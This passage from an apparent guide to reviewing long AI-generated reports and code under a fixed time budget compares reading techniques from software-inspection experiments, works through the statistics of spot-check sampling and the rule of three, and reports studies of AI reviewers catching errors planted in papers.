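Cushing and Bodner provide direct experimental support for reading aloud. According to The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022), participants did much better on the passages they read aloud, yet even afterwards they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally effective, so reviewers can't rely on their own impression of whether it works for them. Reading aloud probably helps because a person who has to pronounce every word can't skip the predictable ones, but it won't reveal a false claim that sounds right.

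Reading aloud is slow. At 150 words a minute, a 40-page report takes more than two hours, over half of a four-hour budget. A three-page summary takes ten minutes, which seems a good use of time because many people will read only the summary. Fagan's inspections use a different technique, paraphrasing aloud, which tests understanding as well as attention.

The evidence for changing the layout is weaker. Mouthaan and Vitello conclude that larger characters, up to a point, and wider line spacing help, though much of their evidence comes from research on ordinary reading. Font seems to matter less. Showing only a small part of the text at a time might help people concentrate, but it could make distant passages harder to compare.

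People often recommend printing the report, but there is little evidence that it helps. Vitello found that most experiments showed no significant difference between screen and paper. The significant differences usually favoured paper, but differences in speed appeared only in studies from the 1980s and 1990s, when screens were worse. Spreadsheets may be an exception, since people in one experiment found more planted errors on printed copies than on screen. A reviewer who prefers paper can use it, but it is unlikely to make up for a lack of time.

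The benefit of giving the report to someone who hasn't seen it is also uncertain. The experiments on familiar text suggest that a new reader starts at a disadvantage, at least for spelling, and a new reader also needs time to get oriented. In Panko's groups, a second person found some errors the first one missed, but this doesn't show that the second person has to be new to the text. If the first reviewer helped to plan the report and shares its assumptions, an outsider is probably worth the extra time. Otherwise it may be better to choose a second reader who knows the subject, and to have them read the report before they see the first reviewer's list of errors.

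## Choosing a structured reading technique

People asked to find the errors in a document often read it for its conclusions instead, as many did in Cole's study of the trial report. When several people read it in the same way, they also tend to miss the same errors. Software researchers have tried to solve both problems with structured reading techniques, written procedures that specify what reviewers should look for and in what order. In most of them, the reviewer also writes something while reading, such as a set of tests or a summary.

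| Technique | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Checklist reading | Answers a list of questions about the document |
| Scenario-based reading | Follows a procedure for finding one class of error |
| Perspective-based reading | Does part of the job of someone who will use the document |
| Usage-based reading | Traces a ranked list of tasks through the document, the most important first |
| Stepwise abstraction | Writes down what each part does and compares the result with the specification |

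Some papers use "scenario-based reading" more broadly, so that it includes perspective-based reading, and call the narrower kind "defect-based reading".

### Checklists and scenarios

Reviewers have used checklists since the 1970s. The questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", usually come from errors found in earlier work. Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, cite a recommended maximum of one page, or about 25 questions. They also list common weaknesses: the questions are often too general, reviewers may not know where to look for the answers, and the list won't include kinds of error that never came up before.

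In scenario-based reading, each team member follows a different procedure instead of answering questions. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, used three procedures to find inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions. The person responsible for data types goes through the data objects one by one and checks that the document specifies each consistently.

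Porter, Votta and Basili first tested this with 48 graduate students, in an experiment published in 1995. Porter and Votta then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Teams of three inspected two requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. One had 24 pages and 42 known errors, and the other had 31 pages and 26 known errors. Everyone read alone for up to two hours before their team met to combine their lists of errors. Student teams found 51% of the errors with scenarios and 35% without them. Professional teams found 38% with scenarios and 21% without them.

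The 21% combines teams that used a checklist with teams that had no guidance. In the individual team results, the unguided professionals found about 26% and those with a checklist only 16%. Each figure is an average of four inspections, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but neither experiment gave any sign that a checklist was better than no guidance. The scenarios did well even though, by Porter and Votta's estimate, they addressed only about half of the errors the checklist covered.

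The result did not replicate everywhere. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, summarize three European replications that used the same two documents. Scenarios gave no significant advantage among 30 students in Bari or 24 in Linköping. Among 50 students at Strathclyde, scenarios helped with the document describing a car's cruise control but not with the one describing a water-level monitoring system.

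A later analysis of all five experiments found that the effects differed too much to combine into a single estimate. As possible explanations, it noted that participants in the two successful experiments knew the documents' formal notation better, and that cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. The data aren't sufficient to test either explanation. If familiarity is the reason, a procedure for finding errors mainly helps people who already understand the material, and someone reviewing AI-written code in an unfamiliar programming language may need to spend the time learning how the code works instead.

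### Reading as someone who will use the document

In perspective-based reading, one reviewer might read as a tester, another as a developer and a third as a future user. The developer drafts a design, the user drafts a manual, and the tester writes a test for every requirement. For each test, the tester asks whether they have enough information to write it, whether another requirement would lead to a contradictory result, and whether the test would give the right value in the right units. They also ask whether a developer could interpret the requirement differently, and whether the requirement makes sense given the general description.

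Writing tests for requirements can expose omissions that are easy to miss in ordinary reading. For example, to test a requirement that a cash machine keep the card "after several wrong attempts", a reviewer needs to know how many attempts, which the requirement doesn't specify.

Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested the technique on 12 NASA software developers in 1994 and 14 in 1995. Each developer reviewed two documents with their usual method and, two days later, two others from one of the three perspectives. The general documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and the others came from NASA's work on flight dynamics. The researchers planted errors in all of them. To estimate what teams would find, they combined the error lists of three developers who had worked separately.

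| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, general | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

In 1995, the pooled results were significantly better with perspectives for both kinds of document. For single readers, the difference was significant only for the general documents in 1995. Everyone used their usual method first, so practice could account for some of the improvement, and there was no control group to measure how much.

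Some participants also didn't follow the procedure. Less experienced people seemed to follow it more closely, and one of them said, "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" More experienced people were more likely to return to their usual method.

In two later experiments with 51 and 66 students, perspective readers also caught a larger share of the errors. In the larger experiment, though, they found fewer errors per hour than unguided readers, and the most experienced participants did not benefit significantly. In a third experiment, with 48 students, those given more detailed instructions took longer than those given the original ones but did not find more errors. These results are discouraging for a reviewer with a fixed budget, who needs to find more errors in the same time.

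The case for using several perspectives rests on the assumption that they reveal different errors. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten for each perspective, who read the cash machine and parking garage documents. They found no significant difference in which errors the three groups caught. Their counts for each error also make it possible to calculate what teams of three would have found on average:

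| Document | Errors | Found by three different perspectives | Found by three readers with the same perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking garage | 30 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Cash machine | 29 | 14.9 | 14.4 |

Mixing perspectives made almost no difference. The advantage in other experiments may therefore come from giving each reader a concrete task, whether or not the tasks differ. The experiment had only five readers per perspective for each document, so it could have missed a small benefit.

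Sabaliauskaite and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with a checklist. They gave 59 students up to two hours to find 15 planted errors in 18- or 24-page sets of design diagrams. Individual scores were nearly the same, at 69% for perspectives and 70% for the checklist. Perspective readers finished sooner, probably because they looked only at the diagrams relevant to their role, but they spent more time per error found. When the researchers combined the lists of three readers, the checklist teams did better.

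The way they divided the diagrams may explain this. Two types of diagram contained 7 of the 15 errors. All three members of a checklist team examined each of these types, but only one member of each perspective team did. Many practitioners worry about losing this overlap, and Porter and colleagues suggest this worry is one reason teams rarely give reviewers narrow roles. In an earlier experiment with 18 people, however, perspective teams were 41% more effective than checklist teams, so it isn't clear which technique is generally better.

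### Reading for the most important uses first

Most of these experiments counted all errors equally. Usage-based reading is meant to catch the errors that would do the most harm to users. It starts from a list of use cases, which are descriptions of things people do with the system, such as an operator sending a taxi to a customer. Someone ranks them by importance to the users before the review. The reviewer then works as follows:

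1. Look briefly through the document, the use cases and the requirements.
2. Take the highest-ranked use case and trace it through the document, checking every step against the requirements and noting any errors.
3. Continue with the next use case until none remain or time runs out.

In a "time-controlled" version, each use case also has a time limit, and the more important ones usually get more time.

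In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin tested the ranked version on the design of a taxi management system. Eleven students used ranked use cases and twelve used an 18-question checklist. Both groups had up to 2 hours 45 minutes to prepare and inspect. The design contained 38 errors, nearly all of them real mistakes its writers had made. Before the experiment, three people sorted 36 of the 38 by importance to users.

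The average usage-based reader found 75% more of the most serious errors and 28% more of the middle group than the average checklist reader, who found 63% more of the minor ones. Usage-based readers found 21% more errors overall, but that difference was not statistically significant. The technique's effect was therefore clearer on which errors people found than on how many. Usage-based readers also found their first error after an average of 54 minutes, 20 minutes earlier than checklist readers, which is useful if the review might have to stop early.

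The replications support the result, although the evidence is not very independent. Thelin, Andersson and colleagues repeated the comparison and confirmed the result, but two of them had also run the original experiment. In *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s Usage Based Reading experiment*, seven people performed slightly better than comparable participants in the original, but the study did not compare the technique with another.

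The main risk of usage-based reading is a bad ranking of use cases. If nobody lists an administrator's ability to delete customer records as a use case, the reviewer may never look at the code that controls it. Usage-based readers also did worse than checklist readers on minor errors, which matters when many small errors together make a document unreliable.

### Writing down what each part does

Stepwise abstraction works from the bottom up. The reviewer reads a small piece of code and writes a sentence saying what it does. They combine these sentences into a description of the whole function, then combine the function descriptions until they have described the complete program. They compare this description with the specification. Any difference points to an error in the code, the specification or the reviewer's understanding. Basili discusses the technique in an account of NASA's efforts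 to improve its software.

Abstraction can help a reviewer compare distant passages. In the earlier example, one function returns a distance in metres and another, 1,500 lines later, treats it as feet. If the reviewer writes "returns the distance to the depot in metres" for the first and "adds up distances in feet" for the second, the two descriptions may be on the same page of notes. This works only if the notes include the conflicting detail, in this case the units. A reviewer who writes "calculates the distance" for both functions will still miss the error.

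The reviewer should write the descriptions from the code itself, not from the agent's summary. The summary may describe what the agent was supposed to build, and would then match the specification even where the code doesn't. The specification for AI-written work is often just the original prompt, so the reviewer may first have to write down what a correct result would look like.

Abstraction takes a lot of time. If a 2,000-line change has 80 functions and each description takes three minutes to write, the descriptions alone use up a four-hour budget. None of the experiments above included abstraction, so they don't show whether it finds more errors than other ways of using those four hours.

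### What the techniques can do about length

The documents in these experiments were short, and readers had more time per page than many reviewers of AI-written reports do.

| Experiment | Pages | Reading time allowed | Minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and colleagues, 1995, general documents | 16–17 | 2 hours | 7.1–7.5 |
| Sabaliauskaite and colleagues | 18 and 24 | 2 hours | 6.7 and 5.0 |
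| Porter and Votta | 24 and 31 | 2 hours | 5.0 and 3.9 |
| A 60-page report | 60 | 2 hours | 2.0 |

Thelin and colleagues also describe their design document as fairly small for a real project.

The NASA experiment provides some indirect evidence that document length affects error detection. In 1994, the flight dynamics documents were 27 pages long, which participants considered too long to analyse properly in one session, so Basili and colleagues shortened them for 1995. Readers using their usual method found 14% of the errors in these documents in 1994 and 47% in 1995. For the general documents, which stayed about the same length, the share rose only from 21% to 25%.

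The shorter documents may not be the only reason for the gain of 33 percentage points. The 1995 participants were different people, and they had practised on a sample flight dynamics document, which the 1994 participants had not. But the gain is much larger than any difference between reading techniques in the experiment, so a team that can have a report cut to the pages it needs should probably do that before choosing a reading technique.

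If the report has to stay long, usage-based reading deals most directly with a fixed budget, because the reviewer works through tasks in ranked order and only the lowest-ranked ones are left when time runs out. It is similar to reading the riskiest files first, except that the reviewer follows each task through several files instead of finishing one file at a time.

Perspectives save reading time only if each person skips the parts that don't matter to their role. All the readers in Basili's experiment received the complete document, so its gains don't show that a team can divide the pages without losing anything. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues did divide the pages in their Osaka experiment, and the perspective teams did worse.

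With abstraction, the reviewer compares a few pages of notes instead of the full text, but still has to read everything once. Checklists alone don't solve the problem of length, since the same questions take longer to answer for 60 pages than for 20. Scenarios, like separate proofreading passes, narrow what each reviewer looks for, which saves time if reviewers can find the relevant passages without reading the rest closely.

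### From requirements documents to AI-written work

All of these experiments are more than 20 years old and used requirements or designs, not finished code or reports. The recent studies of AI-written work described earlier measured the length of changes, how reviewers commented, or how well they judged short answers. None of them assigned people different reading techniques. The closest recent test of guidance is Bouraffa and colleagues' experiment on file order, which did not measure how many errors reviewers found.

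Checklists may be even less useful for AI-written reports than for the older documents, because many standard questions are about things AI systems usually get right on the surface. The answer to "Does every claim have a citation?" may be yes even when several of the sources don't support the claims they're cited for. A better instruction, closer to a scenario than a checklist question, would be "Open the source and copy the sentence that supports the claim". The reviewer can't follow it without doing the check, and the copied sentences let a colleague see what the reviewer checked.

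### Six hours for a 60-page report

Suppose an AI system writes a 60-page report for a bus company considering electric buses. Three reviewers have two hours each. If each reads the whole report, they have two minutes per page, or 250 words a minute at 500 words a page. This is about ordinary reading speed and leaves no time to look anything up.

With a checklist, reviewers would do better to take 20 pages each, which allows six minutes per page. They could check that every total adds up, every price has a year and every forecast has a stated basis. But they may miss a contradiction between chapters read by different people, such as one chapter assuming that a battery lasts eight years and another assuming twelve.

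A scenario plan divides the work by type of error. One reviewer lists every figure that appears more than once and compares the entries. A second checks 40 claims against their sources, at three minutes each. A third compares the report with the company's original request and looks for missing topics, such as whether the buses can run in winter. Each reviewer searches all 60 pages but ignores most of the content.

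For perspective-based reading, a finance officer rebuilds the budget from the report's figures, a depot manager drafts a charging schedule, and an engineer writes the technical requirements for a supplier. If each task needs 25 pages, they have 4.8 minutes per page, and 15 page readings are left over for overlap. Before they start, they should check that every page has an assigned reader. Otherwise a chapter on passenger numbers might go unread because none of the three tasks requires it.

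In an abstraction plan, each reviewer spends 90 minutes on ten two-page sections, nine minutes per section, writing down each one's main claim, figures and assumptions. In the remaining half hour, the reviewers compare all 30 entries with each other and with the report's recommendation. They would probably notice the two battery lifetimes, but they would have no time to check whether either figure is right.

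The usage-based plan starts with the decisions the company will base on the report. The most important is whether to buy the buses, followed by how many to buy and where to charge them. Suppose the first decision depends on 15 of the 60 pages. Each reviewer then spends 80 minutes on those pages and 40 minutes on the other 45 pages.

The exponential detection law gives a rough estimate of what this can achieve. At the density found in the audits of 40-page reports, a 60-page report would have 9 errors. Suppose 3 of them are serious, all in the 15 key pages, and each reviewer covers 5 pages an hour.

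| Plan | Serious errors found | Other errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every page | 1.2 of 3 | 2.4 of 6 | 3.5 of 9 |
| Two-thirds of the time on the 15 key pages | 2.2 of 3 | 1.2 of 6 | 3.4 of 9 |

The total hardly changes, but the reviewers find nearly twice as many serious errors and half as many others, much as in Thelin's experiment. If the ranking is wrong and all the serious errors are in the other 45 pages, the reviewers find only about 0.6 of the 3, half as many as with equal time, so it is worth asking the person who will make the decision to do the ranking.

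These techniques can also work together. For this report, a sensible plan would combine the usage-based division of time with different tasks for the three reviewers:

1. Before the review, the manager who commissioned the report ranks the decisions and marks the pages that the most important one depends on.
2. For 80 minutes, all three reviewers work on the marked pages. One recalculates the figures, one opens the sources, and one looks for missing costs and unstated assumptions.
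3. For the next 30 minutes, each goes quickly through 15 of the other pages and writes down the main figures and assumptions.
4. In the last ten minutes, they compare these notes with the marked pages and record which claims nobody checked.

No experiment has tested this combination. The evidence is strongest for ranking by importance, weaker for giving each reader a concrete task, and weakest for giving readers different tasks. The tasks differ here mainly so that two people don't waste limited time opening the same sources.

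## Checking a random sample instead of the whole

In the bus company's report, one reviewer had time to check 40 of perhaps several hundred claims against their sources. This is a *spot check*, a careful review of a chosen part that leaves the rest unread. If the reviewer picked the 40 claims at random and all of them are right, that is good evidence that the report's error density is low. It is weaker evidence about how many errors are left, because that number also depends on the length of the unread part.

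### How often a sample misses every error

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, 2 of them false, and the reviewer checks 5 at random. The first claim they pick is true with probability 38/40. If it is, 37 of the other 39 are true, so the second is true with probability 37/39, and so on. The chance that all five are true is

38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = 76%

For *b* checks of *n* claims, *f* of them false, the same steps give

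chance of missing all *f* = (n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

If both the sample and the number of false claims are small compared with *n*, every factor is close to 1 − f/n, and the product is close to e^(−bf/n). This has the same form as the exponential detection law, with bf/n as the average number of false claims in the sample. In the example, the approximation gives 78%, close to the exact figure. For 5 checks of 10 claims, it gives 37% when the exact figure is 22%, so it is too inaccurate to use when the reviewer checks a large share of the claims.

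### What a pass is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, used this formula to work out how much to trust an artifact that has passed a spot check. In their model, a sound artifact has no false or unsupported claims and an unsound one has *f*. An artifact passes if the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the sample. Their main quantity is the *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that an artifact is sound given that it passed. If *p* is the probability that it was sound before the check, and *q* is the chance that an unsound artifact passes, Bayes' rule gives

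predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The table shows what the formulas give for 5 checks, 2 false claims in each unsound artifact, and a *p* of 50%.

| Claims in the artifact | Chance that an unsound artifact passes | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

At 80 claims, a pass raises the probability that the artifact is sound only from 50% to 53%. The share of all artifacts that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watches the pass rate might think quality had improved.

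Keeping the predictive value at 0.8 takes 5 checks for an artifact with 10 claims and 40 for one with 80. Keeping it at 0.9 takes 7 checks for the shorter artifact and 53 for the longer one. Whether 0.8 is enough depends on how the harm of accepting an unsound artifact compares with the benefit of accepting a sound one. If the harm is four times the benefit, acceptance is worthwhile at 0.8 or above. Five checks that find no errors would then justify accepting the 10-claim artifact but not a longer one.

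Bańka and Chudziak tested the formulas by simulation. They assembled artifacts from claims that two fact-checking benchmarks had already labeled as supported or not, then drew random samples from the artifacts. The results matched the formulas almost exactly, as expected, because the simulated reviewer always picked claims at random and always recognized a false one. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how well people review. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that real outputs may also contain errors that occur together or matter more than others.

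Giving short and long artifacts the same 50% chance of being error-free is a less obvious limitation. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, 74% of 10-claim artifacts are error-free but only 9% of 80-claim ones are. Finding no errors in five checked claims raises these figures to just 86% and 10%, because when errors are independent and their rate is known, the sample gives no information about the unchecked claims. For long outputs, estimating the number of errors is usually more useful than asking whether there are any.

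### Why length hardly affects a density estimate

In another simulation, Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims in every unsound artifact false, so the number of false claims grew with length. The predictive value of a pass fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. It would level off at about 0.75 for longer artifacts, because five random claims from a very long unsound artifact are all true with probability 0.8^5, or 33%.

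The number of random checks needed to find an error depends on the error density, the share of claims that are false. Two false claims are 20% of a 10-claim artifact but 2.5% of an 80-claim one, so finding an error usually takes more checks in the longer artifact. If the density stays the same, each check is as likely to find an error in a long artifact as in a short one.

Auditors of company accounts judge thousands of transactions from a small sample. The British accounting regulator's standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (FRC, 2022), says that the number of items in a large population has a "negligible effect" on the sample size an auditor needs. The American standard, *AS 2315* (PCAOB), says much the same.

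Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random claims and finds 10 false. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Claims in the report | Estimated share false | Estimated errors in the unread part |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10%, give or take 4 points | 10 (2 to 18) |
| 400 | 10%, give or take 5 points | 30 (10 to 50) |
| 800 | 10%, give or take 6 points | 70 (26 to 114) |

The density estimate is nearly as precise for the longest report as for the shortest. But the expected number of unread errors grows sevenfold, and the uncertainty in that number roughly fivefold. A fixed number of checks is therefore enough to monitor whether an agent's work is getting better or worse, but it can't keep the number of escaped errors constant as reports get longer.

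### What a clean sample rules out

If a reviewer checks *k* random claims and finds no errors, then by the *rule of three* they can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*k* of all the claims are false. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might think it couldn't happen.

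To derive it, let *r* be the share of claims that are false. The chance that *k* checks find nothing is about (1 − r)^k. The bound is the value of *r* at which this chance is down to 5%:

(1 − r)^k = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Even at 20 checks, the rule gives 15%, close to the exact value of 14%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, the chance that a page has one is probably below 15%.

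If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5%. In a 600-claim report, that bound allows for about 27 false claims among the 540 unchecked ones. In a 1,200-claim report, it allows for about 57 among the 1,140 unchecked ones.

These are worst cases, so they shouldn't be used in a plan as the expected number of errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the sample with prior knowledge. Suppose the team's earlier audits found that 2% of claims were false, and the team weights those audits as equal to 100 checked claims. Adding the 60 clean checks gives 2 false claims in 160, or 1.25%. The best estimate for the 540 unchecked claims is then about 7 errors, far fewer than the worst case of 27.

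The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every false claim they check. If they catch only half, 60 checks count as 30, and the bound rises from 5% to 10%. A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves so little time for each claim that the reviewer misses more.

### Reading everything thinly or a part carefully

For example, suppose a reviewer with a covered length of 400 lines is checking a 1,600-line code change that contains 8 errors (5 per 1,000 lines). They can spend all their time on a random quarter of the change or spread it over the whole. The table shows the average number of errors they find each way if detection follows the exponential law ("steady") or the S-shaped curve ("slow start").

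| Lines read | Errors in those lines | Found, steady | Found, slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 800 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

As with reading speed, reading all 1,600 lines quickly finds slightly more errors than reading 400 carefully if detection is steady (1.8 against 1.3), but far fewer if it starts slowly (0.5 against 1.3).

A reviewer who carefully reads a quarter of the change catches 63% of the errors in that quarter, or 16% of all the errors. Skimming the whole change in the same time is better only if it catches more than 16%, and under the exponential law it catches 22%. A quick look may well be enough to catch misspelled names and leftover debugging code, but it is unlikely to be enough for claims that the reviewer has to look up.

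A careful reader may also do better than the exponential law suggests. Someone who reads 400 lines in order and catches everything finds both errors in them, which is slightly more than thin reading finds in the whole change. So the two approaches perform about equally well when errors are easy to see, and the sample is much better when they aren't.

The engineer Rolf Götz argues for sampling in Modern Analyst's *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice*. He describes a method, developed by Tom and Kai Gilb, in which people check one to three pages of a document against written rules, at a few pages an hour, however long the document is. Götz says it finds significantly more defects than a full review with the same effort. In his project, checkers read about 3% of the pages of nearly 100 descriptions of a planned system, and the writers revised their work until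 a sample had at most 8 defects per page. Over about two rounds, defects fell from roughly 24 per page to 8.

This was one practitioner's project without a control group, and part of the benefit came from the writers learning from the sample and correcting pages that nobody had checked. An AI agent could do something similar if the reviewer described an error and asked it to search the rest of the output for others like it, but Götz's results don't show how well that would work.

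Careful sampling also lets a reviewer estimate how many errors remain. A reviewer who skims 1,600 lines and finds two errors usually doesn't know what share they missed. But a sample from a single change gives a poor estimate too. In the example, the careful reader has a 28% chance of finding nothing, even though the change contains 8 errors on average. The team can do better by pooling samples from similar changes. Twenty such samples would yield about 25 errors, enough to estimate the average error density to within about 40%.

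### Random samples and risky passages

Reviewers who start with the passages most likely to be wrong find more errors, but they can't use that sample to estimate how many errors are in the rest. In *Audit Sampling*, Ang (2013) makes this point about auditors who pick out large or unusual transactions.

The PCAOB standard resolves the conflict by having the auditor examine every item where an undetected misstatement would be unacceptable, then sample the others. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 60 of a report's 600 claims. They check all 20 claims that the recommendation depends on and find 3 false, then check 40 of the other 580 at random and find 2 false. The 5% error rate in the random sample suggests that 27 of the 540 unchecked claims are false. Pooling both groups would give an error rate of 5 in 60 and an estimate of 45, which is too high because the important claims were more error-prone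 than the others.

Sampling can also help a reviewer find the risky parts. *Sample-Driven Inspections*, by Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin, describes a method in which the reviewer samples every document, ranks the documents by the number of faults found, and spends the remaining time on those with the most. The paper's simulation had ten documents with 10 to 100 faults each and enough time to inspect 55% of the total. When the reviewer first sampled 20% of each document, the inspected parts contained 68% of all the faults, or 63% when faults were unevenly distributed within documents. Choosing documents at random would cover 55% of the faults, and a reviewer who knew the worst documents in advance could cover 77%.

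In *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness*, Runeson and Thelin (2003) tried the method on data from industrial inspections of requirements documents. It beat random selection in most cases, even though the faults were spread fairly evenly.

The same procedure could rank the chapters of a report or the files of a code change, but only if the samples contain enough errors. The simulated documents had 55 faults on average, so a typical reviewer who caught 30% would find about three in each sample. In the 1,600-line change with 8 errors, the same reviewer checking a 20% sample would find about half an error in total, which is too little to rank the files. In that case, it is better to judge risk by what each file does.

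Sampling a text can't reveal what it omits. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and a reviewer who samples lines from a report likewise can't tell that it never mentions winter driving. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the original request. Contradictions are also hard to find by sampling, because a random quarter of the lines includes both conflicting lines only about one time in 16.

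### When errors cluster

A random sample of claims is tedious to check, because each claim may come from a different chapter and rely on a different source. Reading one chapter from start to finish is quicker, but the FRC advises auditors against sampling a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

Suppose a report has ten chapters of 60 claims each, and all 30 of its false claims are in one chapter because the agent misread a source there.

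| Sample of 60 claims | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|
| One whole chapter, chosen at random | 90% |
| 60 claims from anywhere in the report | 4% |
| 6 random claims from each chapter | 1% |

Sampling a few claims from every chapter works best here because the sample always includes claims from the bad chapter. Single lines of code make little sense without context, so the reviewer should sample whole functions, ideally a few from each file. The reviewer will probably learn more about the whole change from ten functions in ten files than from ten neighbouring functions that the agent wrote in the same way.

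Clustering also makes the rule of three's upper limit on the error rate too low for samples taken in blocks. If the claims in a chapter tend to be right or wrong together, finding no errors in 60 claims from one chapter is closer to one clean check than to 60 independent ones.

### When one error should trigger a full review

If a team reviews the whole of a long AI output whenever the sample contains an error, the sample is often pointless. When 5% of claims are false, a reviewer who checks 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so the full review nearly always follows. When 0.5% are false, the chance is 26%, and the rule starts to distinguish good reports from bad ones. For less accurate agents, the team should set the trigger well above the usual error count. If it expects 3 errors in 60 checks, it should see 7 or more only about 3% of the time, so finding 7 is a good reason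 to review the whole report.

When auditors find an error in a sample, they often extend the sample before doing a full check. In an example from the audit firm Linford & Co, the auditor checks whether 25 employees took a required training course, finds one who didn't, and extends the sample to 40. If the other 15 checks are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of employees who missed the course is about 11%, the same as if the first 25 checks had all been clean.

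Costs can help set the error rate above which a full review is worthwhile. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of accepting a defective one, according to Baudin (2017). If checking a claim takes three minutes and missing a false one wastes an hour, the threshold is 5%. Checking every claim saves time overall when the error rate is higher than that, and checking none saves time when it is lower. The rule is all-or-nothing because it treats every item as equally likely to be wrong, which makes every check equally worthwhile.

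Deming considered sampling a waste of money, but his rule requires knowing the error density, which a reviewer usually doesn't know for a new agent or a new kind of task. About 60 checks that find no errors are enough to show that the density is below 5%. If the density is above the rule's threshold and a full review would take 30 hours, a reviewer with four hours can't follow the rule and should ask for more time or return the report.

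The kind of error matters as well as the count. The FRC suggests that when several errors share a feature, the auditor may check every item that has it. If the agent read thousands as millions in one table, the reviewer should check every figure from that table, which is much quicker than a full review. The FRC allows an auditor to dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, and only after further checks have shown that the other items are unaffected.

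An invented source or test result is more serious than a wrong digit, because the agent may have invented other material elsewhere. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction between fraud and ordinary mistakes. One fabrication can justify a full review even if the rest of the sample has no errors.

If there is no time for a full review, the reviewer can return the artifact to the agent with a description of what went wrong. They should then draw a new sample from the revised version. The agent has probably corrected the claims in the old sample, so checking them again would show little about the rest.

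## Adding AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find errors in finished work. It doesn't get tired, and it is cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents per paper for the model that caught the most errors. At that price, a team with a fixed review budget can have every line of a long output checked, but AI reviewers may also miss more in long inputs, and a person still has to judge what they report.

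### Why escaped errors can still grow faster than length

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of errors in outputs of any length, and judging its reports takes no time. A person then has four hours to look for the remaining errors and, as in the opening example, misses 30% of them in a 1,000-line output and 55% in a 2,000-line output.

| Change | Errors present | Left by the AI reviewer | Escaped after human review | Escaped without the AI reviewer |
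|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2,000 lines | 20 | 8 | 4.4 | 11 |

The AI reviewer prevents 60% of the escapes at both lengths. Doubling the length still multiplies the remaining escapes by 3.7, because the person has half as much time per line. If the AI reviewer caught only 50% of the errors in the longer change, 5.5 would escape, 4.6 times as many as in the shorter change. The table also assumes that people and AI reviewers miss errors independently, which is probably too optimistic.

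### What AI reviewers catch in ordinary papers

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting parts of it. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven errors they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The benchmark did not measure false alarms, and Litvak spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying them all by hand.

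Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions on what to check.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
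| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The model mattered most, and detailed instructions helped the weaker models more than the stronger ones. As with human proofreaders, detection also depended heavily on the type of error. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. The researchers' own system, which has to open the cited papers, caught 47% of those citations. Claude Code, an AI agent that could have opened the papers but never did, caught 27%. Making an important check compulsory is safer than leaving it optional for the AI reviewer.

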